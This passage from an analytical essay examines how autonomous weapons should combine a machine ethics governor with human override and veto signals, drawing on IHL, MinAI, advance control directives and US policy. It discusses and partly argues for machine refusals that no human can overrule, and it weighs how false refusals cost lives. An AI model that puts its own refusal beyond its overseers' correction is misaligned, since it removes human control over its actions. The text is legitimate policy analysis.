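The timing is less of a coincidence than it looks, because the same bus causes both changes. The switch is most likely to go wrong when the human and the governor have both detected a reason not to fire. If the override stays on, they do not have to act at nearly the same time. The operator could stop the attack while G is true, and a minute later the governor could detect the bus and set G to false, which would turn the operator's stop into permission to fire. The stopping procedure could have the same effect, because the design lets an operator remove obligations when he stops an attack,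 and the governor sets G to false when it has no obligation to act on.

The two-key rule should prevent the shot, because turning a refusal into permission requires a second person. But the software can't determine from the press of a switch alone whether the operator wants to stop the attack or release it. If it treats the press as a request to release the attack, it will wait for the second key and the stop command will be lost. Then if the bus drives away and G becomes true again, the weapon may fire although the operator believes he has stopped it. However, the design has quite different procedures for stopping and releasing, and a button marked "don't shoot" implies a separate control, so a careful engineer would probably not implement the table literally.

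Separate signals remove the ambiguity:

final permission = (G OR A) AND NOT V

V now blocks the weapon whether G is true or false, so it doesn't matter if the governor changes its result first. V also prevails under this formula if one officer sends A and another sends V. However, a single mistaken operator can block an attack that two people have authorised.

The 2021 Department of Defense guide recommends considering a time limit for every safety-significant command and telling the operator whenever the system rejects one. Both rules suit A, which should expire quickly and apply only when there is a refusal by the governor to override. V should instead stay in force until someone deliberately withdraws it, and the system should accept it even when the governor is already refusing to fire, because the governor's result may change again.

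A short time limit still leaves a gap. Two people might release the attack on the cemetery just before an ambulance drives in. G was false already, so nothing in the formula changes, and A still lets the weapon fire. Because the governor reports its reasons for refusing, a designer could tie A to the reasons that the two people actually saw:

final permission = (both people have set aside every current reason for refusal) AND NOT V

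If the governor has no reason to refuse, the first condition is met automatically. If the ambulance triggers a new prohibition, the release lapses until both people have looked at it. This is also closer than the truth table to the published procedure, in which operators tick off violations one at a time. In the table, a single override reverses the whole result, even if operators have lifted only one of two prohibitions.

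### Catastrophe as a reason to break the law

This explains how people could release an attack the robot has refused, but not why they should be able to release one that the law forbids. To justify that, Arkin and colleagues draw on the philosopher Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) describes four attitudes to the laws of war. An army can ignore the laws when doing so seems to bring more benefit than harm, let them erode as its cause comes to seem more urgent and the enemy's rights less important, obey them whatever the consequences, or obey them until it faces an "imminent catastrophe". Arkin and colleagues want the robot always to obey the laws, and would let only humans override them on the grounds of imminent catastrophe.

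Walzer thinks people keep their rights even in a catastrophe. Those rights are "still standing at the very moment they are overridden", and whoever overrides them must bear the guilt. This view fits a design with many warnings and required signatures. His main example is the British bombing of German cities when Britain seemed close to defeat by Nazi Germany and had few other ways to strike back, but he thought most of the bombing came after the emergency had passed.

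IHL contains no general exception of this kind. Its rules already allow for military necessity, and a commander can rely on necessity only where a rule provides for it. The 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property, for example, allows a waiver for "imperative military necessity". Its 1999 protocol narrows the waiver and normally reserves the decision to attack for an officer commanding at least a battalion. The rule against directing attacks at civilians has no such waiver. In the *Hostages* case of 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg rejected the argument that military necessity could justify breaking the positive rules of war.

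A few neighbouring parts of the law might support Walzer's view. The strongest support is the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the judges could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" with a state's survival at stake. But the court also held that IHL applies to nuclear weapons, and its doubt about them does little to justify letting a drone attack a clinic. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state can sometimes plead necessity when it faces a grave and imminent peril, though not if the obligation it broke rules out the plea. Some states also claim a narrow right of reprisal, which is an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy stop its own violations. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I, it reserved such a right, but only after a warning and a decision at the highest level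 of government.

An individual may also have a defence of duress, which the statute of the International Criminal Court recognises for some people who act under a threat of death or serious injury. Duress can spare a person punishment, but it does not make the attack lawful. So an operator who uses A for Walzer's reason will usually be breaking IHL, and Walzer would agree that the operator has done wrong. The Geneva Conventions also oblige states to respect the law "in all circumstances", which is hard to reconcile with building a weapon control whose stated purpose is to break it.

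The argument also doesn't support entrusting the decision to an operator and his immediate superior, as the design does. Walzer is concerned with the fate of whole nations, which they are rarely in a position to judge, and a single drone attack will rarely avert a national catastrophe anyway. If catastrophe were the only reason for having A, a government should make the decision.

Arkin gives a more ordinary reason in Communications of the ACM, where A is for cases in which the robot reports that it can't engage a target "and the human operator insists it can". The operator thinks the governor has made a mistake and is not asking to break the law. Such mistakes are bound to happen more often than imminent catastrophes.

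### Correcting a fact or setting aside a rule

Suppose the drone's map marks a building as a hospital, but the hospital moved away last month and a rocket battery has taken over the building. The commander has pictures from this morning that show the battery there. He accepts the rule that protects hospitals and disputes only that this building is one. Under the published design, he must still acknowledge that he is violating the medical rule, tick it off and let the system report him to the lawyers. A commander who knowingly attacks a hospital full of patients leaves much the same record.

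The two attacks have little in common legally. The first is lawful if the pictures are right and it satisfies the other rules. If the pictures are misleading, lawyers will judge the commander on the information reasonably available to him at the time, and an honest mistake of fact may mean he lacked the intent required for a war crime. The second commander made no mistake of fact, so he has no such defence. In an intermediate case, rocket crews have moved in but the patients are still there. The hospital may then lose its protection, but normally only after the enemy ignores a warning, and any attack must still be proportionate.

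A better design would let the commander correct the statement and then run the governor again. With the hospital removed from its evidence, the governor would still run all its other tests, and it might refuse because of the apartments next door. Correcting a fact is a smaller intervention than releasing the weapon directly, which bypasses those tests.

Factual errors are likely to be common. In 2012, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner conceded in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that accurate target discrimination was beyond the state of the art in most situations, although they expected machines to surpass humans eventually. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but an informant or an intercepted radio call might still reveal who is inside a building when a camera outside can't.

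A dishonest commander could abuse the power to correct facts. If he wants to hit the hospital, he can report that it is empty, and the governor will allow the attack without warning him of a violation. This could be worse than an open override. A designer could reduce the risk by recording the source and time of each correction, and by requiring two people for any correction that removes protection from someone. One person would be enough to add protection, for instance by reporting children in a house. The record would also be more useful to investigators than a bare override, because they can check whether a hospital was empty at nine in the morning but can't tell what someone believed from the fact that he pressed A.

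Some disagreements are about neither a fact nor a willingness to break the law. The governor's separate rules and settings make it possible to handle each kind differently:

| The commander's objection | Example | A suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| A statement is false | The hospital has moved | Correct it and run the governor again |
| The orders are incomplete | No order covers this kind of target | Get a new order from someone with the authority to issue it |
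| A setting is out of date | A general has joined the convoy | Change the target's value on the record and run the governor again |
| The encoded rule is stricter than the law | Soldiers are standing near a cemetery | Let two people set that rule aside for this attack, with legal advice |
| The law forbids the attack, but he wants to make it anyway | The hospital is full of patients | Refuse, unless the designers accept Walzer's argument |

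The categories will sometimes overlap. Whether a man digging beside a road is taking a direct part in hostilities depends on what he is burying and on how a lawyer interprets "direct part". A commander in a hurry may also choose whichever category lets him attack soonest. Still, asking the commander to identify the statement or rule he disputes gives a second person something definite to check, and only overrides in the last row of the table need an argument for breaking the law.

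### Leaving out the power to release an attack

Arkin and colleagues generally advise against using A, and remark that it may be wise to leave it out altogether so that operators have no opportunity to violate the laws of war. They add that the system could then err only by failing to fire, but this is too strong, because a governor that mistakes an ambulance for an army truck can still allow an unlawful attack. Removing A prevents only the unlawful attacks that people would order after the governor had correctly refused.

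In Arkin's survey for the same project, 59 per cent of respondents would let an autonomous robot refuse orders it judged unethical. The typical respondent was a young, educated man who liked robots, so the result is weak evidence of general opinion. A right to refuse is also compatible with letting two officers overrule the refusal. Arkin later summarised the governor in a paper for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017) without mentioning an override in either direction, though that may only have been for brevity.

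The harm from leaving out A depends on whether the commander can correct the governor's facts. If he can't, an outdated map could make the governor refuse to strike a rocket battery for as long as it stays in a former hospital. If he can, the designers could remove the power to break a legal rule and still let him fix many false refusals. But he could then get around a correct refusal by changing the facts, so refusals would be only as firm as the controls on those changes.

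## The case for a machine refusal that no human can overrule

If designers leave out A but keep the human veto, the weapon follows a simple rule:

final permission = G AND NOT V

Under this rule, the weapon does not fire if the component and a human disagree about whether it should. A commander who thinks a refusal is mistaken has to use another weapon.

### Mistaken people and the override

The case for this rule begins with the fact that armed forces still kill civilians even when they try to obey the law. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) describes an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties. Commanders had sometimes decided that the military gain justified the harm, but the vast majority of incidents came from human error. The attackers missed signs that civilians were present, or mistook civilians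 for combatants. Attacks on hospitals had similar causes. American forces struck a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, and the Saudi-led coalition hit several hospitals in Yemen. The hospitals had given the military their locations and were on no-strike lists, but the attackers believed they were military targets.

Giving the attackers an override would not have helped in these cases. A crew that is sure a hospital is an enemy command post will probably assume the refusal is a malfunction and overrule it. A mistaken human feels just as well informed as one who is right, which weakens the best argument for A, that a human may know something the machine does not.

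*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* applies similar reasoning to civilian guns. The 2021 paper describes a hypothetical gun that locks itself when its holder is about to commit a massacre. Letting the holder override the lock would defeat its purpose. Comparing commanders to this shooter is unfair to most of them, because they are trying to obey the law, but the comparison fits an officer who wants revenge for a friend's death.

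*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* also points out that a robot has no fear for its own safety, so it can hold its fire in moments of doubt when a human might rightly shoot in self-defence. This argument is strongest for a drone flying alone, and much weaker if soldiers on the ground are relying on the drone to protect them.

The rule leaves people free to be more merciful than the law requires, because V stops lawful attacks too. A soldier may legally shoot a sleeping enemy, but may also decide not to. A piece from the Institute for Ethics in AI on the significance of choosing not to use force discusses concerns that would remain even if autonomous weapons complied fully with IHL.

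### Minimally-just weapons

The best-known design of this kind is an Australian proposal for "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, which Galliott and Scholz (2018) describe in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*. It deals only with what a weapon must never attack. They contrast MinAI with "maximally-just" AI, which would reason about everything that is ethically permissible, and name Arkin's ethical governor as the most advanced attempt at that.

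In a MinAI weapon, people choose the target and supply its details. The weapon then checks the target area against a short, hard-coded list of protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites, signals of surrender and people who are *hors de combat*. If it unexpectedly detects one of these, it disobeys the order and switches to a failsafe, for instance by aborting the strike. It also logs the event for review. The same software could go into an ordinary guided missile, so the weapon need not be autonomous in the sense used here.

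MinAI differs from Arkin's governor mainly in the default value of G, which Arkin keeps false until an order requires the attack and the attack passes every test. In a MinAI weapon, G is in effect true unless something on the list appears. Galliott and Scholz leave proportionality and the rules of engagement to people because they think complex moral reasoning in a machine creates more opportunities for fatal errors.

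A short list misses many unlawful attacks. Galliott and Scholz mention a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses it, and suggest that AI might prevent such incidents. But a passenger train carries no protective emblem, so their weapon would stop only if somebody had added trains to the list. The weapon would also carry out an attack that kills forty unmarked civilians to destroy one truck.

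Devitt and colleagues, who include Scholz, set out how a MinAI weapon behaves when it and its operator agree or disagree about whether a target is protected. Their eight cases reduce to four rows:

| Operator's judgement | Machine's judgement | If the target really is protected | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Protected | The weapon spares it | The force loses the attack |
| Protected | Not protected | The weapon spares it | The force loses the attack |
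| Not protected | Protected | The weapon spares it | The force loses the attack |
| Not protected | Not protected | The weapon hits it | The attack goes ahead |

A protected target is hit only if the operator and the machine both fail to recognise it. This second check is valuable if they fail for different reasons. A pilot using an infrared sensor may not see a coloured emblem on a hospital roof, but software with access to the hospital's reported location could still identify the building. If both depend on the same infrared picture, the machine adds much less protection.

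### Whether the design really excludes an override

Galliott and Scholz do not describe any command that would make the weapon continue after it has refused. In the third row of the table, Devitt and colleagues write that the machine "prohibits engagement", which also implies that the refusal is final. However, they say in their abstract that "human judgment can direct and override AI recommendations". The most likely explanation is that the abstract refers to the wider information network they propose, in which AI advises people, while the table refers to software inside a weapon, though they don't say so explicitly.

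People can still get around a MinAI weapon's refusal before launch. The weapon reacts only to protected objects that are *unexpected*, and Galliott and Scholz leave the expected ones to the people who plan the attack. If planners know that a building has a red cross on its roof and have decided to strike it anyway, the weapon should not refuse to strike. This makes sense if the building is an ammunition store with a false emblem. But it would also allow a strike on a working hospital that a planner had mistaken for an ammunition store, which is roughly the kind of mistake behind the attacks in Afghanistan and Yemen.

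Galliott and Scholz may also want to leave some hard choices to officers. Their code for MinAI, in *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (2020), has a guideline headed "Military Commanders Decide to Sacrifice Specific Lives". A related Australian product, Athena AI, like MinAI, identifies people and objects that forces may not target, but its results are not binding. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) presents it as a tool to help operators comply with the law and reduce their mental workload.

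### Robots and the duty to disobey

Under customary law, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) states it, every combatant has a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order. Obeying orders is no defence if the soldier knew the act was unlawful, or should have known because it was so obvious. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), Grimal and Pollard argue that robots should refuse some orders too.

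They propose a series of checks. The machine first authenticates the order. It then tests for distinction, proportionality and precautions, and finally compares the order with other treaties, military manuals and the rules of engagement. If the order fails, the machine can respond in three ways:

- **Passive refusal:** it tells the person who gave the order what is wrong, but lets him give a similar order again.
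- **Active refusal:** it rejects the order immediately, but still accepts similar orders later.
- **Preventative refusal:** it rejects the order and blocks similar ones.

Only preventative refusal comes close to a refusal that no human can overrule. Grimal and Pollard argue forcefully for robots that refuse, but they do not support a final refusal of an order to launch nuclear weapons, the case where an unlawful order could do the most damage. They choose passive refusal instead, reasoning that humans will continue to make strategic decisions and that the machine should offer "a word of caution".

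Grimal and Pollard's legal argument has a similar limit. They conclude from the duty of precautions in Article 57 that commanders will sometimes have to use machines that can check an attack, and that such a machine must be able to refuse. But a duty to use a second check does not require commanders to give the machine the final decision. A passive refusal that made the commander review the attack again could satisfy Article 57 just as well.

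The comparison with soldiers supports a short list better than a full governor. A soldier must refuse an obviously illegal order, such as one to shoot prisoners, but he is not expected to work out whether nine civilian deaths are excessive for a fuel depot. The cases on the MinAI list, firing on a marked ambulance or a man with his hands up, are close to the standard example of a manifestly unlawful act. States disagree about which other orders a soldier may refuse. German doctrine lets him refuse an order that violates human dignity or is of no use for service, while under American doctrine only the order's lawfulness matters. If each state programmed its own doctrine into its weapons, allied drones could respond differently to the same order.

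A machine may be better than a soldier at refusing orders. A soldier who disobeys risks his career, his friends' respect and possibly prison. In Britain, disobeying a lawful command can lead to a prison sentence of up to ten years. Grimal and Pollard note that these pressures make people hesitate even when they ought to refuse, and a machine does not feel them.

But the same pressures also discourage soldiers from refusing without good reason, and here the comparison starts to fail. If one gunner wrongly refuses to fire, his commander can explain the situation or ask the next gunner. A thousand drones running the same software will all wrongly refuse in the same circumstances, and the commander may have no replacement for them. A soldier's refusal has never given him a veto over the whole army. The comparison still gives states a reason not to build weapons that will carry out any order,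 however obviously criminal.

### When an override does more harm than good

An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose people or software propose 1,000 attacks, of which 100 are unlawful. The governor blocks 90 of the unlawful attacks but wrongly blocks 45 of the 900 lawful ones. If operators can overrule the governor, they overrule 80 per cent of its wrong refusals and 20 per cent of its right ones. For simplicity, assume nobody uses V.

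| | No governor | Final refusal | Refusal with override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful attacks carried out | 900 | 855 | 891 |
| Unlawful attacks carried out | 100 | 10 | 28 |

These operators are fairly good judges, since they are four times as likely to overrule a wrong refusal as a right one. Even so, the override nearly triples the number of unlawful attacks. There are twice as many right refusals as wrong ones, so overruling even a small share of the right ones leads to many unlawful attacks. The force regains 36 lawful attacks but also carries out 18 more unlawful ones.

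Final refusal is the better policy if making an unlawful attack is more than twice as bad as losing a lawful one. Many people would say it is much more than twice as bad, because a force that loses a lawful attack can often make it later or by other means.

Different rates can reverse the result. Each row below changes one thing in the original example:

| Change | Lawful attacks regained | Unlawful attacks added | Ratio |
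|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 18 | 2 |
| Operators overrule only 2% of right refusals | 36 | 1.8 | 20 |
| Two people must agree, and they judge independently | 28.8 | 3.6 | 8 |
| The governor wrongly blocks 20% of lawful attacks | 144 | 18 | 8 |
| Only 10 of the 1,000 proposed attacks are unlawful | 39.6 | 1.8 | 22 |

If an unlawful attack is ten times as bad as a lost lawful one, the override is worth having only in the rows with ratios of 20 and 22. With the other rates unchanged, it would be justified only if operators overruled fewer than 4 per cent of correct refusals.

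The last row may matter most in practice. When a force proposes very few unlawful attacks, most of the governor's refusals are mistakes, and an override mainly corrects them. When a force is careless or vengeful, more of the refusals are correct, so an override does more damage. Unfortunately, a state deciding whether to include an override will probably assume its own force is the careful kind.

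The numbers also help explain why a final refusal suits a short list. Suppose a MinAI weapon blocks only 30 of the 100 unlawful attacks but wrongly blocks just 5 lawful ones. If the same operators could override it, they would allow 4 of those lawful attacks but also 6 of the unlawful ones, so an override would make little sense. But even without an override, the weapon would let through 70 unlawful attacks, compared with 10 for the full governor.

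### False refusals that cost lives

The effect of a single false refusal is easy to miss in a table of totals. If a rocket launcher is firing on a town and an ambulance is parked thirty metres from the launcher, attacking the launcher may well be proportionate. A MinAI weapon that detects the red cross in the target area would still abort. Its sensors would have worked correctly, but its rule is stricter than the law, and people in the town may die as a result.

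Devitt and colleagues accept that forces will sometimes call off a strike for no good reason, but expect this to be rare. Designers can limit the problem by having the weapon keep checking, so that it can attack once an ambulance, for example, has driven away. They could also define the protected area by the expected blast instead of everything the camera can see. The commander may also be able to strike with something else, such as artillery in range or a drone without the component.

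Sometimes he will have none of these, and people will die whom an override could have saved. Supporters of the rule have to defend it as a policy that does better over many attacks, even though it does worse in this one. An override is most valuable when friendly lives seem to depend on firing at once, but that is also when people are most likely to misuse it. The American strike on the hospital in 2015, for example, was meant to defend forces on the ground. A commander watching rockets land on a town may therefore be wrong to think that his case is an exception.

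A weapon that protects people from incoming fire may therefore need a different rule from a drone that hunts trucks in a city. If a ship's defences wrongly refuse to shoot down a missile, the crew may die within seconds, and few civilians are likely to be near the missile. A refusal by the drone usually does less harm, and an attack wrongly released in a city can do far more.

### Enemies who misuse protected signs

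If a weapon never fires at a red cross, an enemy can protect a tank by painting one on it. A refusal that no human can overrule makes this trick more attractive, because a commander who recognizes it still can't make the weapon fire.

Painting a red cross on a tank merely to avoid being bombed is illegal. Galliott and Scholz call this trick perfidy under Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, but that article covers deception used to kill, injure or capture an adversary. Article 38, which forbids improper use of the emblem, fits better. Displaying the emblem does not make a tank protected, so refusing to attack it would be a false refusal. Since some armies ignore the law, the ban offers little protection against the trick.

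One technical reply is for the software to check whether the cross appears on something shaped like a tank. Forces could also ask the Red Cross whether it has a vehicle in the area. Devitt and colleagues want aid organisations to send authenticated digital messages giving their locations through a system called Whiteflag, which would be harder to fake than paint. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues likewise argue in *A next generation protective emblem* that the visible emblem has not kept pace with autonomous weapons. But a real ambulance may have a broken transmitter, so a weapon that relied only on digital signals would endanger some of the people it was supposed to protect.

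Galliott and Scholz rely most on the distinction between expected and unexpected objects. Once intelligence officers know that the enemy is marking its tanks with red crosses, planners can take that into account before launch. This works for a known tank in a known place, but not well for a tank that the weapon encounters by chance. If planners respond by programming the weapon to treat red crosses as expected everywhere, they remove the protection for ambulances too.

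False surrender is harder to handle. Soldiers could raise their hands whenever a drone appears and pick up their rifles after it leaves. A soldier who does this loses the protection of Article 41, but a drone can't take prisoners and may be gone by then. The force could keep the drone overhead until troops arrive to capture the soldiers, though this ties up the drone. If that is impossible, some enemies will escape, and a supporter of final refusal has to prefer that to killing people who are honestly giving up.

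### What a commander gives up

Many officers dislike the idea of a weapon that will not obey them. In Ethik und Militär's *If you do without superior technologies you forgo the ability to act*, an interviewee says it makes no operational sense to send something uncontrollable into a changing battlefield, even for a few seconds or minutes, because it removes all flexibility. Commanders also have to plan around what their weapons will do. If several drones abort halfway through an assault, the infantry relying on them may be stranded in the open.

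A commander never had authority to order an unlawful attack, so a correct refusal takes away nothing he was entitled to. But he does lose the power to correct wrong refusals. He still chooses the weapon, target and time, and he can stop an attack. He also knows about the restriction before the mission, so he can keep another weapon in reserve. His loss of control is real but more limited than the objection suggests.

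Aviation offers a partial precedent. Grimal and Pollard compare a robot's refusal to an anti-stall system, which takes over when a pilot has raised the aircraft's nose too far. They also acknowledge that such software failed on the Boeing 737 Max. A faulty sensor caused it to push the nose down repeatedly, and two crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded the fleet in 2019. A weapon that refuses to fire is different because it normally doesn't have to make a dangerous movement. A missile already in flight is an exception because it must come down somewhere. Grimal and Pollard suggest that it could withdraw or destroy itself, but either could be dangerous over a city.

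A refusal that no human can overrule also has a practical limit, because people write the software and can change it. A final refusal keeps them from changing the result during an attack, when they are under the most pressure. Between missions, somebody must still be able to fix a list that causes the weapon to mistake a supermarket's logo for a red cross. Galliott and Scholz note that adding MinAI to a weapon would require a legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which covers new weapons and, according to the ICRC's commentary, modified ones. By the same reasoning, removing an item from the list should probably require a review. That would make it harder for a commander to delete hospitals from the list in anger, but it would also delay a legitimate change when the enemy is using red crosses to protect its tanks.

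## The case for exercising command before the weapon is released

Both rules so far include a live veto, which depends on a working communications link. An underwater drone may have no link for days, and an aircraft can lose its link to jamming. Supporters of a third position think this matters less than it seems to, because a commander controls a weapon mainly by deciding before release what it may attack, where, for how long, and what must make it stop. They would keep V wherever it is practical, but they don't think an attack is out of human control merely because V could not have reached the weapon.

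### Autonomous control as human control

Armies have long used weapons that nobody can recall. A gun crew controls a shell by choosing the target and when to fire, and can do nothing more once the shell is in the air. On this view, an autonomous weapon differs mainly in how much people must decide in advance. Its software carries out their decisions about targets and limits, so people still control the weapon, but they do so earlier.

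*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) develops the argument in detail. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, also led the work on how MinAI weapons and their operators might disagree. She prefers to speak of command because it makes somebody answerable for a weapon without requiring constant direct control. People can feel responsible for things that happen long after they act, like a gardener who harvests six months after planting. She also cites the legal scholar Rain Liivoja and his co-authors, who hold that a device can remain under command while distant in space and time, provided that an identifiable person directs its activities and answers for them.

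Live supervision also has limits. A missile-defence system may act faster than anyone can follow, a swarm may present too many decisions at once, and an underwater vehicle may do nothing notable for days. In any of these cases, a person at a console might understand less than a planner who had spent a week on the mission.

The comparison with a shell is imperfect because an autonomous weapon can select its own target. A crew that shells a bridge has chosen that bridge, but a commander who sends a weapon to look for rocket launchers gives it a description to apply to objects he has never seen. He controls the result only as far as he can predict which objects will match. Devitt treats it as an open question whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough, so the claim that autonomous control is human control holds better for some weapons and places than for others.

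### Advance control directives

Since the 1970s, patients have used advance care directives to record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. Devitt proposes an equivalent, the advance control directive, for machines that will act when nobody can intervene. A commander signs the directive before deployment, permitting some actions for a set period and prohibiting others. Her less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners. She does not argue for any particular weapon, but thinks that if using an autonomous weapon is justified at all, the weapon should have a directive.

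Most of the work happens during planning. The commander works with legal advisers, simulation experts, decision scientists and people who know the technology and the operation. They run the system through simulated missions, slowing down the fast ones to examine each decision and speeding up the slow ones so that they stay alert. They use the results to set the conditions that will trigger each action. In the field, the weapon compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and acts within the limits. It also keeps a record, which the commander receives when contact resumes.

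Devitt suggests nine kinds of content and leaves the details to each state:

- a general description of the system, including its range, sensors and vulnerabilities
- the terrain, weather and other conditions in which it can operate
- the types of mission the directive authorises, with their parameters
- the legal obligations and other rules that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
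- who is responsible for what, separating functions the manufacturer designed from behaviour the commander authorised
- safety procedures
- plans for recovering a damaged system
- the records it must keep for review afterwards

Much of the case for the directive depends on abort conditions, but they have no entry of their own and would presumably go under the mission parameters or the safety procedures.

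The commander who prepares the directive signs it and needs to know the system intimately. Devitt tentatively suggests that this commander's superior, who may command several such systems, should understand the main decision points in each directive and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment. She considers whether the whole planning team should share responsibility, but prefers to assign responsibility for each action to specific people, because other states need to know who is accountable for a use of force.

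A commander who signs an authorisation is morally responsible only if he also decided freely, knew enough about the circumstances and was capable of the task. Devitt borrows this test from medicine, where a patient's directive may be invalid if the doctors misled him, and carries more weight if he discussed it with them several times. By the same standard, a commander whose staff showed him only the successful simulations has not really authorised the failures. This standard requires far more than Arkin's responsibility advisor, which has the operator read and acknowledge a series of screens before a mission. Devitt warns against turning such decisions into box-ticking.

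Devitt admits that advance care directives have a discouraging record in medicine. They have helped some patients, such as people with dementia, but much evidence shows no link between them and the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few people can foresee the choices they will face. She answers that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will not depart from the agreement. Those features make a weapon more likely to follow its directive, but they do not improve its planners' foresight, so it will still follow the directive in situations that none of them imagined.

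Another difference is that a relative or doctor following a patient's directive can recognise that the patient never meant it to cover this case, while a weapon that is out of contact has nobody to make that judgement. A machine-ethics component could do a small part of that job by checking each attack against general rules as well as the scenarios in the directive.

### A mission order

Suppose that enemy rocket launchers fire on a town every night from a farming valley, and that jamming cuts off all contact with anything flying there. The commander decides to send an autonomous drone. This invented order sets its limits:

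| Part of the order | What the commander decides |
|---|---|
| Target | No more than two rocket launchers of a named military type |
| Area | The open fields, leaving out the village and the road |
| Time | 2 a.m. to 4 a.m. tonight |
| Civilian harm | No attack if there is a building, a civilian vehicle or an unidentified person in the danger area |
| Other reasons to hold fire | A protected emblem, a sign of surrender or a faulty sensor |
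| Loss of contact | Continue within these limits, then return |
| Signatures | The commander, after legal advice, and his superior |

Under this order, the drone does not have to judge what is proportionate. The commander has already judged that destroying a launcher in an empty field would be, and he has excluded almost everything else, including some lawful attacks. At 2.20 the drone finds a launcher alone in a field and destroys it. At 2.50 it finds the second one beside a barn and holds its fire, although a lawyer might well have approved the attack.

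At 3.15 a scout telephones the commander to say that several families have fled the village and are sleeping under tarpaulins in the field next to the barn. At 3.30 the launcher drives out into that field. The drone's sensors register the launcher and some farm rubbish but no buildings, other vehicles or people, so it attacks. The commander has known for fifteen minutes that such an attack could kill the families, but he has had no way to stop it.

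In terms of the three signals, the order is a set of vetoes that the commander gives in advance. If the drone also carries an ethics component, the rule is:

final permission = (inside the limits) AND (no stop condition is true) AND G AND NOT V

V has no effect until contact returns. The rule leaves out A because a commander who signed it in advance would be overruling a refusal before he knew what had caused it. If he already knows, for example, that the enemy is painting red crosses on its launchers, he can put that in the order instead.

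### Cancelling an attack without contact

Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended once the reason for stopping "becomes apparent", but the treaty does not specify to whom. In the valley, it became apparent to the commander, but the drone did not detect it. The order was designed for the opposite case, in which the drone detects a reason to stop that is not apparent to the commander.

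On a strict reading, the commander broke the rule, because this paragraph contains no exception for attacks that nobody can stop. The International Committee of the Red Cross states the customary version less strictly, as a duty to do everything feasible to cancel. The customary version fits ordinary practice better, since few lawyers would blame a pilot for failing to recall a missile after a bus had turned into the street. Under it, the commander probably did nothing wrong at 3.15.

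But he must also justify his 2 a.m. decision. Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians, and feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods. Those duties applied when he chose a weapon he could not contact for two hours. Otherwise a commander could avoid the duty to cancel by switching off his radio. If he could have hit the launchers with a weapon that stayed in contact, or sent the drone on shorter flights, he may have broken the law before the drone took off. If it had made six twenty-minute flights, returning to radio range after each, he could have passed on the scout's report at 3.20, ten minutes before the attack.

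The time limit is therefore one of his most important controls. A missile is usually out of reach for minutes, while an autonomous weapon might be out of reach for days. Suppose that something happens in the valley about once every 50 hours that should stop an attack and that the drone cannot detect. If these events are random, the chance of at least one in T hours is 1 − e^(−T/50):

| Time out of contact | Chance of at least one such event |
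|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.3% |
| 2 hours | 4% |
| 24 hours | 38% |
| 1 week | 97% |

The figures depend on the place. A weapon that may attack only warships might go for weeks out at sea before anything comparable happened, while two hours could be too long in a valley full of refugees.

Whether limits set in advance can satisfy Article 57(2)(b) also depends on what changes. If the order lists the change and the sensors can detect it, as with the barn, the drone stops when it should and may well do so sooner than an operator would. The commander has then met his duty through the machine. If the sensors can detect the change but the planners did not think of it, a component with more general rules might still stop the attack. If only someone elsewhere knows of the change, no software on the drone will help. The commander can only make such a change less likely to matter, by keeping the mission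 short and the area empty.

Outdated information causes the same problem before launch. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a mistaken American strike on a girls' school early in the war in Iran, after reportedly outdated data had labelled the school a military facility. Planners who relied on the same data could have written a careful directive, had it signed at every level and still authorised that strike.

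The order must also specify what the weapon does when it loses contact unexpectedly. An enemy with a jammer can stop every attack if the weapon always turns back, or remove the commander's veto if it always continues. A compromise is to let the authority to attack expire unless the commander renews it, say every twenty minutes. The weapon can then continue through a short interruption without anyone having to rely on a two-hour-old picture of a field.

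The third position is reasonable for brief missions against distinctive military objects in places with few civilians, where its supporters can fairly say that a live veto would add little. Their case is much weaker for a long search among civilians, because the commander may learn something important but be unable to act on it.

### What American policy requires

The main official version of this view comes from the United States. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the American delegation told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment varies with the setting.

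The directive does not require a human in the loop, and much of it sets out how to get an autonomous weapon approved. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". In 2026, a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe American practice, but it is hard to reconcile with the directive's text.

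Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. At the first review, the officials must verify that people can exercise judgement "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". This wording suits the third position because it allows judgement exercised during planning to count.

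The officials also check that the weapon will stay within its commander's limits on time and area. Lawyers review it before both decisions. A substantial later change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment can require a new review. So no mission order for the drone in the valley should go beyond what the officials approved, however carefully the commander drafts it.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

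- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only objects as targets
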